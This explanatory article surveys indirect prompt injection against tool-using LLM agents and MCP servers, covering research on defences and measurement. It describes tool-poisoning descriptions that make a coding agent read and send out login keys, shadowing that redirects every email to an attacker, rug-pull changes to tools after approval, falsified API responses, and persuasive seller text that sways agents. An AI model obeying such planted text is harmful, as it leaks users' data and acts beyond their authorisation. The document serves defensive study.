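# Indirect Prompt Injection Through External Tools, Web APIs and Search Results, and the Code Execution It Can Enable

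## How LLM applications use tools, and what indirect prompt injection is

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It can't look up today's air fares or send an email by itself, so developers build LLM applications, which are programs that connect a model to tools. A tool is software that the application can call for the model, such as a search engine, a calculator, an email client or a web API (an address where one program requests data from another). An application that calls tools in a loop, using each result to choose its next step, is called an agent.

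In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions into text that an LLM application will later fetch, such as a web page, a product listing or an email, without interacting with the model directly. The model reads this text along with the rest of its input and may follow the instructions as if they came from the developer or the user. The harm depends mostly on the tools the application can use. In the worst cases, the attacker runs their own code on someone else's computer.

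### One tool call, step by step

In a harmless example, a small travel company builds an assistant that compares flights and gives it three tools: a flight search run by an outside firm, a calculator the company wrote itself, and an email tool from a mail service. A traveller asks the assistant to find the cheapest return flight from Lisbon to Oslo in May with one checked bag and send the answer to her sister.

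1. The application sends the model a bundle of text: the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the traveller's request. Each tool comes with a name, a plain-text description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it takes.
2. The model replies with a structured call in place of an answer. The call contains the name of the search tool and the arguments to pass to it: Lisbon, Oslo, the dates.
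3. The application reads the name and the arguments out of that reply and runs the search.
4. The application sends a second request, which holds everything from the first one plus the model's call and the search results.
5. The model continues from there. It may call the calculator to add a bag fee to each fare, then the email tool, and once it needs no more tools it writes its final answer.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, the two companies' guides for developers, both describe this loop. Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." It emits a request, and ordinary software decides whether and how to carry it out. The model receives the tool's schema, description and results, but not its program code.

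The model's maker can also run the tool. For web search, Anthropic's servers can repeat the loop (search, read, search again) several times before the developer's application receives any reply. This saves the developer work, but the developer's code can't check a page before the model reads it.

A model's context is all the text available to it at a given moment. By the time the flight assistant writes its email, the context contains text written by quite a few people, most of whom have never met the traveller.

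| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Could an outsider have written it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the assistant | The travel company (developer) | No |
| Description of the calculator | The travel company | No |
| Description of the flight search | The search firm (tool provider) | Yes |
| Description of the email tool | The mail service (tool provider) | Yes |
| The request about Oslo | The traveller (user) | No |
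| The calls to the three tools | The model | Not directly, but the calls depend on all the other text |
| Search results | The search firm's software, passing on text from airlines, booking sites and reviewers | Yes |
| The calculator's result | The travel company's code | No, it is a number |
| Confirmation that the email went out | The mail service | Yes |

The rows with a "yes" are untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the developer or the user could have written. Nearly all of it will be harmless, but the application usually can't identify the exceptions.

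According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API combines tool definitions and the developer's own prompt into a single system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the top of the context. OpenAI also injects tool definitions into the system message. So when an outside firm writes a tool's description, that firm's text appears alongside the developer's instructions. The model relies on these descriptions to decide which tools to call and when, which is why Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance".

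In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the application returns a tool's result inside a message with the role "user", the same role used for the traveller's own words, but in a block marked as a tool result. OpenAI gives tool output its own type. Both labels record which tool delivered the text, but not that the airline wrote one line and an anonymous reviewer wrote the next. The content can be structured data or plain prose, and in OpenAI's words, "The model will interpret that string as needed." Because every new request repeats what came before, a sentence from the search results is still in the context when the model fills in the address line of the email.

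### The Model Context Protocol

In the flight example, the travel company connected three tools by hand. Connecting thirty that way would be tedious, and each new data source used to need its own custom connection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces those connections with a common one. Anthropic published it in November 2024 with *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. A tool provider runs an MCP server, the application acts as a client, and any client can connect to any server. At launch, Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, among others.

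The application mainly sends the server two kinds of request. The first asks for a list of tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and schemas. Later, when the model has written a call, the application forwards it to the server and gets a result back. These steps are the same as before, except that the server now supplies the descriptions and its list of tools may change over time. The developer may therefore never have read the descriptions that the model receives.

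Tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, that applications show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, and that they validate results before passing them to the model. These are "should" clauses, so an application can skip them and still comply. The specification does require applications to treat annotations, which are optional notes from the server about how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they trust the server.

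MCP has spread quickly. With the release of 28 July 2026, the protocol's blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported fourfold growth since the start of the year. Anthropic no longer runs the standard alone. According to TFiR's *Model Context Protocol Goes Stateless for Enterprise AI*, the specification is now overseen by the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

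That July release also shows how much tool use depends on models acting on what tools return. MCP now keeps no session between calls. If a shopping server needs to keep track of a basket, it returns an identifier as ordinary text, and the model copies that identifier into its next call. A model that ignored everything in its tool results would be safe from injection through them, but it could not do tasks like this one.

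### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" predates most of these tools. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was told to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction, and GPT-3 followed it instead of translating. A day later, the developer Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He has since made clear that he named the flaw but did not discover it.

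Willison chose the name for its likeness to SQL injection, an old flaw in software that uses databases. In SQL injection, a programmer builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's text, and a malicious visitor types something that the database treats as a further command. The well-known fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never mistakes one for the other. Willison at first hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how current models work.

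Goodside's examples are all direct prompt injection, in which the person typing to the model supplies text that overrides the developer's instructions. In the flight example, a traveller might get the assistant to drop its travel instructions and write her history essay. The victim, if there is one, is the travel company, which pays to generate the essay.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) describes attacks in which someone other than the user does the prompting. It calls this *indirect* prompt injection, because the overriding text comes from content that the application fetches. In this case the traveller asks an honest question, the search results contain the attacker's text, and she is usually the one harmed. The attacker needs no account with the travel company and no access to its systems. They only need to write something that a search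 is likely to return, or send an email to an inbox that an assistant reads. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

People often confuse both kinds of prompt injection with jailbreaking, a mistake Willison (2024) complains about. By the definitions collected in Willison (2025), *Prompt injection*, jailbreaking means trying to get past the safety filters built into the model itself, as when a user coaxes it into describing how to make a weapon. Prompt injection is an attack on the application, and it is possible only when the application combines trusted text from the developer with untrusted text from somebody else.

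Jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection call for different defences. A filter trained on jailbreaking attempts may well catch a request for a napalm recipe, but it may also let through an email asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures to some address. The email is an attack because of who sent it, but its wording is inoffensive and the user might have written the same request herself.

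Prompt injection and jailbreaking sometimes overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the developer's prompt, so an injection that overrides the prompt also jailbreaks the product. Willison notes that jailbreaking methods can also break defences against injection. Researchers use the terms even more loosely. For example, Greshake and colleagues count getting around content restrictions as one use of prompt injection.

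### Who plants the text, and what it can do

Planted instructions come from either the tool provider or public data. The provider writes the tool's description and controls what the tool returns, so if the flight-search firm is dishonest, or someone has broken into its servers, all of that text is suspect. With public data, the tool works as intended but returns a page, review or message that an outsider wrote. Dropping a bad provider removes only the first source, because a search tool from an honest provider will still fetch text written by outsiders.

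Some cases fall in between. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a seller who can write only the material about its own product and has no access to the user's data, the agent's instructions or its tools. In the flight example, this would be an airline writing its own listing. The study compared neutral product material with material containing instructions for the agent. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six models, including GPT-5, played the users. The instructions raised the simulated users' approval rate for the seller's product by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three test environments. These results show that a seller can have a large effect with very little access, but no real shoppers took part, so they don't show how often people would approve the product.

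Planted text can cause three kinds of harm. The first is leaked data, such as the traveller's booking details or old emails reaching someone who shouldn't have them. The second is unwanted actions, where the assistant sends a message, changes a record or recommends a flight because a stranger wanted it to. The third is code execution, discussed below. In October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the risk to the company's browsing agent in a statement that Willison reproduces. His examples ranged from biasing the agent's opinion while it shops to getting it to fetch and leak private data or credentials.

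Greshake and colleagues drew up a longer list, which includes fraud, the spread of malware, and denial of service (making the assistant unusable). Most of these are specific uses of a leak or an unwanted action. What an attacker can achieve depends on the application. If a translation program has no private data and no tools, an attacker can do little more than make it produce silly output. If an assistant can read an inbox and send mail, an attacker could use it to steal private emails by sending them out.

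### Two meanings of "code execution"

Greshake and colleagues write in their abstract that processing retrieved prompts "can act as arbitrary code execution". This is an analogy that builds on earlier work comparing an LLM to a computer whose programs are written in ordinary language. A model that follows instructions in a stranger's text resembles a computer running a stranger's program. The injected text can only shape the model's answer and trigger calls to tools that the application already offers. If a sentence in a fare listing makes the flight assistant send an email, that is code execution in this sense, even though no machine has run any software that its owner didn't install.

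Code execution, in the literal sense, means that an attacker's code runs on someone else's computer. Security specialists call this arbitrary code execution, or remote code execution (RCE) when it happens over a network. A model can't do this by producing text alone, because other software has to run the text.

If the travel company's calculator accepts only numbers and arithmetic signs, an injected instruction can at worst make it return a wrong total. But a developer may find it simpler to have the model write a short Python program for each sum and pass it to a Python interpreter, which runs whatever it receives. An early maths tool in LangChain, a popular library for building LLM applications, worked this way, and the flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-29374. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains that the model's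 output becomes the tool's input, and that this output depends on text from the user or, with indirect injection, from outside. Anyone who can steer the model's output can therefore choose the code that the interpreter runs.

Some tools are designed to run code. Anthropic publishes a standard definition for a tool that runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer directly. Coding agents could do little without a tool like this. The developer has already decided to let the model's code run, so safety depends on whose instructions the code carries out and which machine runs it. The shell tool runs commands on whichever machine the application uses, which may be the user's own laptop, while Anthropic's separate code-execution tool runs code on one of Anthropic's servers.

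## Why a model may follow instructions it finds in data

When the flight assistant passes search results to the model, it puts them in a labelled field, separate from the traveller's request. The software that runs the model then joins the fields into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds special tokens to mark where the developer's, the user's and the tool's text begins and ends. The model uses this sequence to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and the calculation starts again. This process produces calls to the email tool as well as sentences.

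A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary model has only one embedding per token. The word "send" therefore starts out as the same numbers whether the developer or an anonymous reviewer wrote it, and the model has to infer its role from the surrounding text. A process called attention then lets each position in the sequence draw on earlier positions, giving some more weight than others, which is how a review can affect the email the model writes later.

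Role markers also influence the model's output because its training included them, but they work only as cues. An operating system blocks programs from writing to a file marked read-only, but no comparable rule enforces a role marker. The model has learned to give text in a tool's field less authority to the extent that its training rewarded this, and other features of the text can outweigh the marker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

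### Learning to follow instructions, but whose?

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on instructions paired with good responses. In a chat product, a valid instruction can appear in the developer's prompt or anywhere in the user's messages. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, give this as one reason models lack a formal separation between instructions and data. Developers can add training examples in which the right response ignores a command that appears in data. A model that then does well on tests may have learned to check who gave the command, or it may only have learned to recognise typical attacks.

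Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, designed experiments to tell these explanations apart. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on a narrow set of examples to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. They then gave the model a set of constraints and a line that lifted them. When the line came from the user, the model correctly refused the forbidden request 99.8% of the time. When the line was in the developer's own prompt, the model still refused 99.2% of the time, although developers are entitled to lift their own constraints. Before fine-tuning, the model had refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second, so the extra training had made it less sensitive to the source.

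In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as either material to process or a request. For example, if the developer's prompt says to classify questions and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?", the model should reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question. The model learned to do this, but its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the developer's and user's text. It had learned to carry out certain types of task regardless of which role they came from.

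Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced that problem, but further tests showed that the model was also treating whatever came nearest the start of the sequence as the developer's instructions. On one test, placing a few bland sentences before the real instruction cut the model's accuracy from 100% to below 50%. The researchers got better results by changing the numbers that mark each token's position, leaving a gap between the developer's tokens and the user's. These were small or old models, and today's leading ones may not share their shortcuts. Still, the results show that a model can pass injection tests without having learned whose instructions to follow.

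### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

The standard fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer named ___". The database parses this command before it puts the visitor's text in the gap, so nothing in the text can change what the command does. If the text contains a database command, the database searches for a customer with that name instead of running it.

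A request to an LLM has separate fields for instructions and tool results, but the model processes them together as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that under the hood of an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions or highlight the data for it, but in his view they are then adding a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

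David C worries that security staff who know SQL injection will expect an equivalent fix and trust products that claim to provide one. He advises them to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for an LLM. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on databases, and he fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build LLMs into most of their applications. He rightly hedges his central claim ("a good chance"), because how current models work doesn't show what a differently built model could do.

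### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused deputy attack, someone tricks a program into using authority that they lack and the program has. Suppose an office print service can read every file on the network and prints any file a member of staff names. A clerk who isn't allowed to open the salary list can get a copy by asking the service to print it, because the service relies on its own permission to read the file when it should check the clerk's.

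The flight assistant can make the same mistake. A stranger who writes a review can't send mail from the traveller's account, but the assistant can, and the mail service receives a properly authorised request. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar et al., 2026) makes the same comparison for agents that run commands on a computer. The attacker has no access to the victim's files or passwords, so they get the agent to use its own access.

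The print service is easy to repair because every request comes from an identifiable person. A model's tool call depends on all the text in the context at once, so the email tool receives no record of whether the traveller or the reviewer prompted the call. Some designs therefore use ordinary software outside the model to track where text came from.

### Measuring separation

In their 2024 paper, Zverev and colleagues proposed a definition of separation that doesn't depend on any particular attack. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction and some data, that returns a probability for every possible output. Take a task *s*, some data *d*, and a short extra request *x*. Put the extra request with the data, then with the instruction, and compare the outputs:

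separation(*g*) = average of D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

D measures how much two probability distributions differ, the plus sign means joining two texts, and the average is over many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. A model that joined its two inputs would behave the same way in both cases and score zero, while one that carried out requests only from the instruction input should score high.

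A real model has far too many possible outputs for anyone to compute this, so the researchers also defined a version that works by counting. Each extra request comes with a "witness", a word that is very likely to appear if the model carries out the request and very unlikely to otherwise. In one item, the task is to judge the mood of a comment about a product launch, and the extra request is to say what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains "murder", the model has carried out the extra request.

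Suppose a model gets ten such items. When the extra request is in the instruction, the witness appears in eight answers, so the model's utility score is 80%. When the extra request is in the data, the witness still appears in six of those eight cases. The model separated instruction from data in the other two, so its separation score is two out of eight, or 25%.

Zverev and colleagues used 9,160 items to test how well nine models separate instructions from data. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B. Larger models did no better, with GPT-4 scoring 20.8% and GPT-3.5 scoring 56.6%. The researchers suspect that stronger models are better at doing two tasks at once, and so tend to carry out both the original instruction and the one in the data. A prompt stating which part was data raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, but GPT-4 had helped to generate the test, and it still carried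 out hundreds of requests from the data. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility score fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

These numbers are now out of date, and the basic test was difficult for the models because it put the data in the user's message, where requests to a chat model normally appear.

### How models represent roles

Separation scores describe a model's outputs, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined its internal state in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles in turn: system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to tell, from the numbers inside the model, which markers surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only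 the effect of the markers.

The next experiment took text written by users in 200 real conversations and wrapped it in tool markers, where an injected command would sit. Across four open models, the classifier gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that this text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. The markers were genuine and correctly placed, so an application that stops outsiders from forging markers would still have this problem. The model represents text that reads like a user's request much as if a user had sent it.

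The classifier's output also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to leak a file, using the same command each time but varying the text around it. The success rate was 2% in the group where the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% in the group where it rated the command most like user text. They conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks. Their evidence comes from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger models may represent roles better.

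### Building the distinction into the model

One remedy for embeddings that don't show a token's role is to change them. *ASIDE*, by Zverev and colleagues, splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), but leaves instruction tokens unchanged. If the application labels a review as data, the model's first layer receives a different embedding for "send" in the review than for "send" in the developer's prompt.

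After ordinary instruction training with no examples of attacks, models with the rotation had separation scores 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than the same models without it. On one test of indirect injection, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. The tests used single exchanges without tools. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to an agent model in *Heads of Security*, and the model largely lost the ability to make usable tool calls.

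Shilov and colleagues' own method modifies a model's attention heads, the units that each set how much weight to give earlier text. It adds learned multipliers that can reduce the weight of untrusted text separately in each head. Suppose one head would split its attention equally between the traveller's request and a command in a review, and the multipliers are 1 and 0.1. The weights become 0.5 and 0.05, which rescale to 91% for the request and 9% for the command. Other heads can leave the review's weight unchanged, so the model can still summarise it.

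The researchers tested this with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They trained an attacking model by trial and error against each target. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the unmodified GPT-OSS-20B and 10% of the time against the version with multipliers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99% and 1%. An attack with full access to the model's internals could still reach a 50% success rate against the modified GPT-OSS-20B, but it needed about three times as much computation.

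The protection has drawbacks. The modified Llama completed 18.3% of one set of agent tasks, down from 33.7%. The modified GPT-OSS-20B also became worse at reporting injections when asked to look for them, flagging 3.1% compared with the original's 11.0%.

### Impossible in principle, or a gap in training?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that ordinary models can't be made fully secure. Their theorem covers models that process trusted and untrusted text together, keep no unalterable mark of where each text came from, and base their tool calls and refusals on this shared processing. They define a model as secure if any two untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions about tools and refusals.

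1. The model can't always recover the source of a text. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible classifier has an error rate of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text have identical internal representations to 1 when these don't overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, the classifier is wrong 5% of the time.
2. Untrusted text reaches the model's decisions through attention.
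3. Training covers a finite number of wordings, but a meaning can have an unlimited number. Correct behaviour on the wordings in training doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every model will fail, since a model may happen to behave correctly on wordings nobody has tested. The third step would also apply to almost anything a model learns. The definition of security fits poorly too, because a model that obeyed every stranger's command, however worded, would be consistent and so would count as secure.

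Pant and colleagues exempt models that mark the source of text in a way outsiders can't alter, and cite *ASIDE* as an early example. But some attacks still succeeded against Shilov and colleagues' modified model, which shows that a reliable mark isn't enough if the model's use of it depends only on training.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade any separation of instructions from data that relies on the model. It bases this on the record of attackers repeatedly getting past defences built into image classifiers, and later those built into language models. The paper also lists separation as an open research problem, including whether anyone can build a practical model that provably achieves it.

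Good evidence indicates that training and design account for much of the failure rate. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 36% of the time, while one trained against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 95% of the time. Better training may well lower such rates further, but no training method so far guarantees that every wording of an attack will fail, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection.

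Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave some attacks possible and get in the way of some legitimate work. A user who asks an agent to install a program may need it to follow the instructions on a web page. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The approval is a claim, so separation would not protect the agent if it were false.

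If a fraudulent payment request and a genuine one arrive in identical emails and the agent can't check which is which, it must pay both with the same probability. If that probability is 70%, the agent will pay 70% of the fraudulent requests and refuse 30% of the genuine ones. Reducing one error increases the other, and a human assistant with only the email to go on would face the same trade-off.

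Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this kind of deception on an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had authorised the assistant to read messages but not to send any. An attacking model wrote emails meant to make a reply seem appropriate, and the assistant sent a reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The attacking model had an advantage because it knew the assistant's instructions and was allowed up to 45 attempts per scenario. An agent that can ask its user or verify who sent a message can avoid some of these errors. The researchers' proof applies only to claims the agent cannot check, and it does not show how common such claims are.

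## Instructions planted by a tool's provider

The model reads the flight-search firm's tool name and description before calling any tool, and the tool's responses afterwards. A hostile firm, or a criminal who has taken over its server, can change any of these months after the travel company tested and approved the tool, even though they can't edit the travel company's code.

### Poisoned descriptions

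The security firm Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). The provider writes instructions to the model into a tool's description, and the model mistakes them for part of how the tool works. Invariant built an MCP tool that added two numbers and connected it to a widely used coding agent. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read files containing the user's login keys, then sent their contents to the tool's server along with the numbers.

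The application asked the user for confirmation before it called the tool, but the dialog showed a short summary and hid the full input, so the user approved what looked like an addition. Users rarely see a tool's full description either. Invariant Labs asked developers to display the text that the model receives, and ten days later it released a scanner for poisoned descriptions, announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025).

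Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, compared what models returned with what four popular desktop applications then did. Three of the four ran the tool the model named, with the inputs it supplied, without checking the call themselves. The fourth sometimes blocked a call and sometimes displayed a refusal but made the call anyway. By default, all four ask the user to approve each call, though three hide the inputs and results unless the user expands them. An "auto-run" mode skips this approval step.

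Nothing checks the tool call against the user's request. Such a check would have been easy in Invariant's case, because adding two numbers doesn't require a key file. It is generally harder for a coding agent, because fixing a bug often means opening files the user never mentioned.

### How one tool's text alters the use of another

The model reads all the tool descriptions together, so a sentence in one of them can affect a call to any other. Invariant's second demonstration connected the agent to a trusted email server and to a malicious server whose adding tool had a false rule about email in its description. The agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. It never called the malicious tool, so the user's log contained only calls to the trusted email tool. Invariant calls this shadowing. Li and Gao later reproduced it in three of their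 four applications with most of the models they tried.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how often poisoned tool descriptions work, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each test adds one poisoned description to the server's genuine ones and gives the model a harmless request. The attack succeeds only if the model uses a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action in the poisoned description, and the poisoned tool itself never runs. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

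The attack success rate averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one input to a tool call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. The two types that made the model call a tool for an unrelated purpose averaged 36.7% and 26.7%.

More capable models often did worse. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. A model with a low rate may therefore have overlooked the planted instruction or been unable to carry it out, rather than recognised an attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused outright most often, did so in under 3% of cases. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

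The same study also tested attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that plants them in tool results, by moving them into tool descriptions. The texts' success rate against Qwen3-8B was 0.1% with reasoning and zero without. A model could therefore pass a test built from such texts and still follow an attack written specifically for a tool description.

### Competing for the model's choice

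Providers were influencing models through descriptions before MCP existed, mostly without any sign of malice. In 2023, ChatGPT users could install third-party tools called plugins from OpenAI's store (OpenAI has since replaced them). *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reviewed 268 plugins from 6 June of that year by reading their specifications and testing those that looked risky. Each plugin had separate descriptions for people and for the model, so a provider could tell them different things.

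One plugin, AMZPRO, helped sellers write product listings, and its description included an instruction for ChatGPT to reply in English. The researchers enabled it and asked a question in Urdu. ChatGPT normally replies in the language of the question, but it answered in English without calling the plugin. This is the same effect as shadowing, but with a trivial consequence.

Other descriptions affected which plugin the model selected. Expedia's description contained an instruction to use its plugin for any travel question. ChatGPT used it without asking which plugin the user preferred, even though two rival travel plugins were also installed. The description of Lexi Shopper, a shopping plugin, mentioned Amazon, and ChatGPT sent it an Amazon request even though the user had asked for no third-party service. When a user asked to shop with Tira, ChatGPT called another company's plugin that also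 sold from Tira's shop. The researchers counted 14 plugins that could capture requests on a whole topic and 12 that could capture requests meant for another plugin.

OpenAI thanked the researchers but replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. Iqbal and colleagues disagreed, pointing to the risks for users and other plugins. It's hard to separate legitimate descriptions from manipulative ones, because a description is supposed to tell the model when to use a tool, and Expedia's did so, though too broadly. A rule against obviously malicious commands wouldn't catch it, yet one of Expedia's rivals might have better served a traveller who wanted the cheapest fare.

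Sometimes the application runs a different tool from the one the model correctly picked. Li and Gao connected the coding application Cursor to two servers that each offered a tool with the same name. Cursor always ran whichever tool came first in its list, even when the model had picked the other. Cursor's developer acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue.

### Manipulated responses

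After the assistant calls a tool, the traveller usually sees the model's answer but not the raw response behind it. If the search firm changes a fare or leaves out a rival airline, she has little reason to suspect it. Comparing the response with a second source could reveal the change, but most applications don't do this because they called the tool to get a fact they didn't have.

Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-3.5-turbo and an early Gemini model. The models answered questions using a weather service, Wikipedia and a news service. The researchers deleted facts from the responses, inserted false ones or replaced true facts with false ones. They targeted locations and temperatures in the weather data, dates in Wikipedia, and people, organisations and places in the news. These were the attack success rates,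 with both weather fields changed at once:

| Source of the response | Model | Deleted | Inserted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.4% | 64.5% | 93.5% |
| Weather service | Gemini | 90.3% | 79.1% | 89.7% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.6% | 30.1% | 73.6% |
| Wikipedia | Gemini | 55.8% | 33.7% | 63.8% |
| News service | GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.0% | 11.8% | 84.4% |
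| News service | Gemini | 80.7% | 8.2% | 70.0% |

Insertion was the least effective, presumably because the model still received the true fact. The high rates for deletion and replacement are to be expected, since in those cases it did not. Zhao and colleagues also found that models tended to resist changes that contradicted their training data, such as an absurd age range for a midlife crisis. Training data can't provide the same protection against a false temperature for this morning. Much of this isn't prompt injection in the strict sense, since a false temperature contains no instruction.

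A tool's response can carry instructions, just as its description can. Li and Gao compared poisoned descriptions with false error messages that a tool returned after deliberately failing. They tested both with three kinds of attack goal on ten combinations of application and model, and the models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the descriptions succeeded 75% of the time and the error messages 88%. There were only five runs of each, so the difference is suggestive at best. Li and Gao present the results as evidence that the attacks are feasible, not as estimates of a general rate.

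A provider can get users to approve its product more often without falsifying anything. In the October 2026 study of product listings described earlier, Wang and colleagues kept every product fact true. They also tested the planted instructions piece by piece, with GPT-5 as both the assistant and the simulated user. In one of the three environments, the user approved the seller's product in 11.8% of cases with neutral material. Instructions to promote the product raised this to 43.8%, asking the agent to relate the product to the user's needs raised it to 79.9%, and adding offers of follow-up help raised it to 88.2%.

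The agent used what it knew about the user to make the personal argument that the seller couldn't write. The product always met the user's basic requirements, so the study doesn't show that an agent can sell people something useless to them. In a smaller test of 25 longer conversations, the simulated user fully approved a provider's goal in six, compared with two without the instructions.

### Changes after approval

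A provider can offer a harmless tool, wait for people to approve it and then change it. Invariant calls this a "rug pull". Willison gives the example of a tool that looks safe on the first day and is sending the user's API keys to an attacker by the seventh. The user typically doesn't notice the change, because the name and icon stay the same and the application doesn't compare the current description with the approved one. The applications that Li and Gao studied, for instance, fetched new descriptions when they restarted and didn't validate them. A common way of launching local MCP servers also downloads the newest version of the program each time.

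*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often published servers change, using the entire official MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their summary, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change left every identifier the same. In 370 servers (4.2%), the registry name stayed the same but the host changed, so an application using that name would connect to a different machine.

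Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the application can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. The census can't show how many providers rewrote their tool descriptions, because none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition.

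### How many published tools are malicious?

Surveys of MCP servers have found very few poisoned descriptions. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025 and searched the descriptions for suspicious phrases. Their program could extract tools from about 31,000 of the listings, some of them duplicates. It flagged 18, most of which were demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. The same study found 833 servers with exploitable programming errors, but these aren't evidence of hostility because an honest provider can make them too.

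Kraishan found no poisoned descriptions in the 14,353 servers whose source code he scanned, and put the upper limit on the share of poisoned servers at 0.027%. That limit looks too low, because the scanner searched for poisoning in tool definitions, which it recovered from only 4,238 repositories. Zero cases in 4,238 would put the limit nearer 0.09%. Kraishan also notes that pattern matching misses disguised instructions. In addition, source code on GitHub may differ from what a remote server sends.

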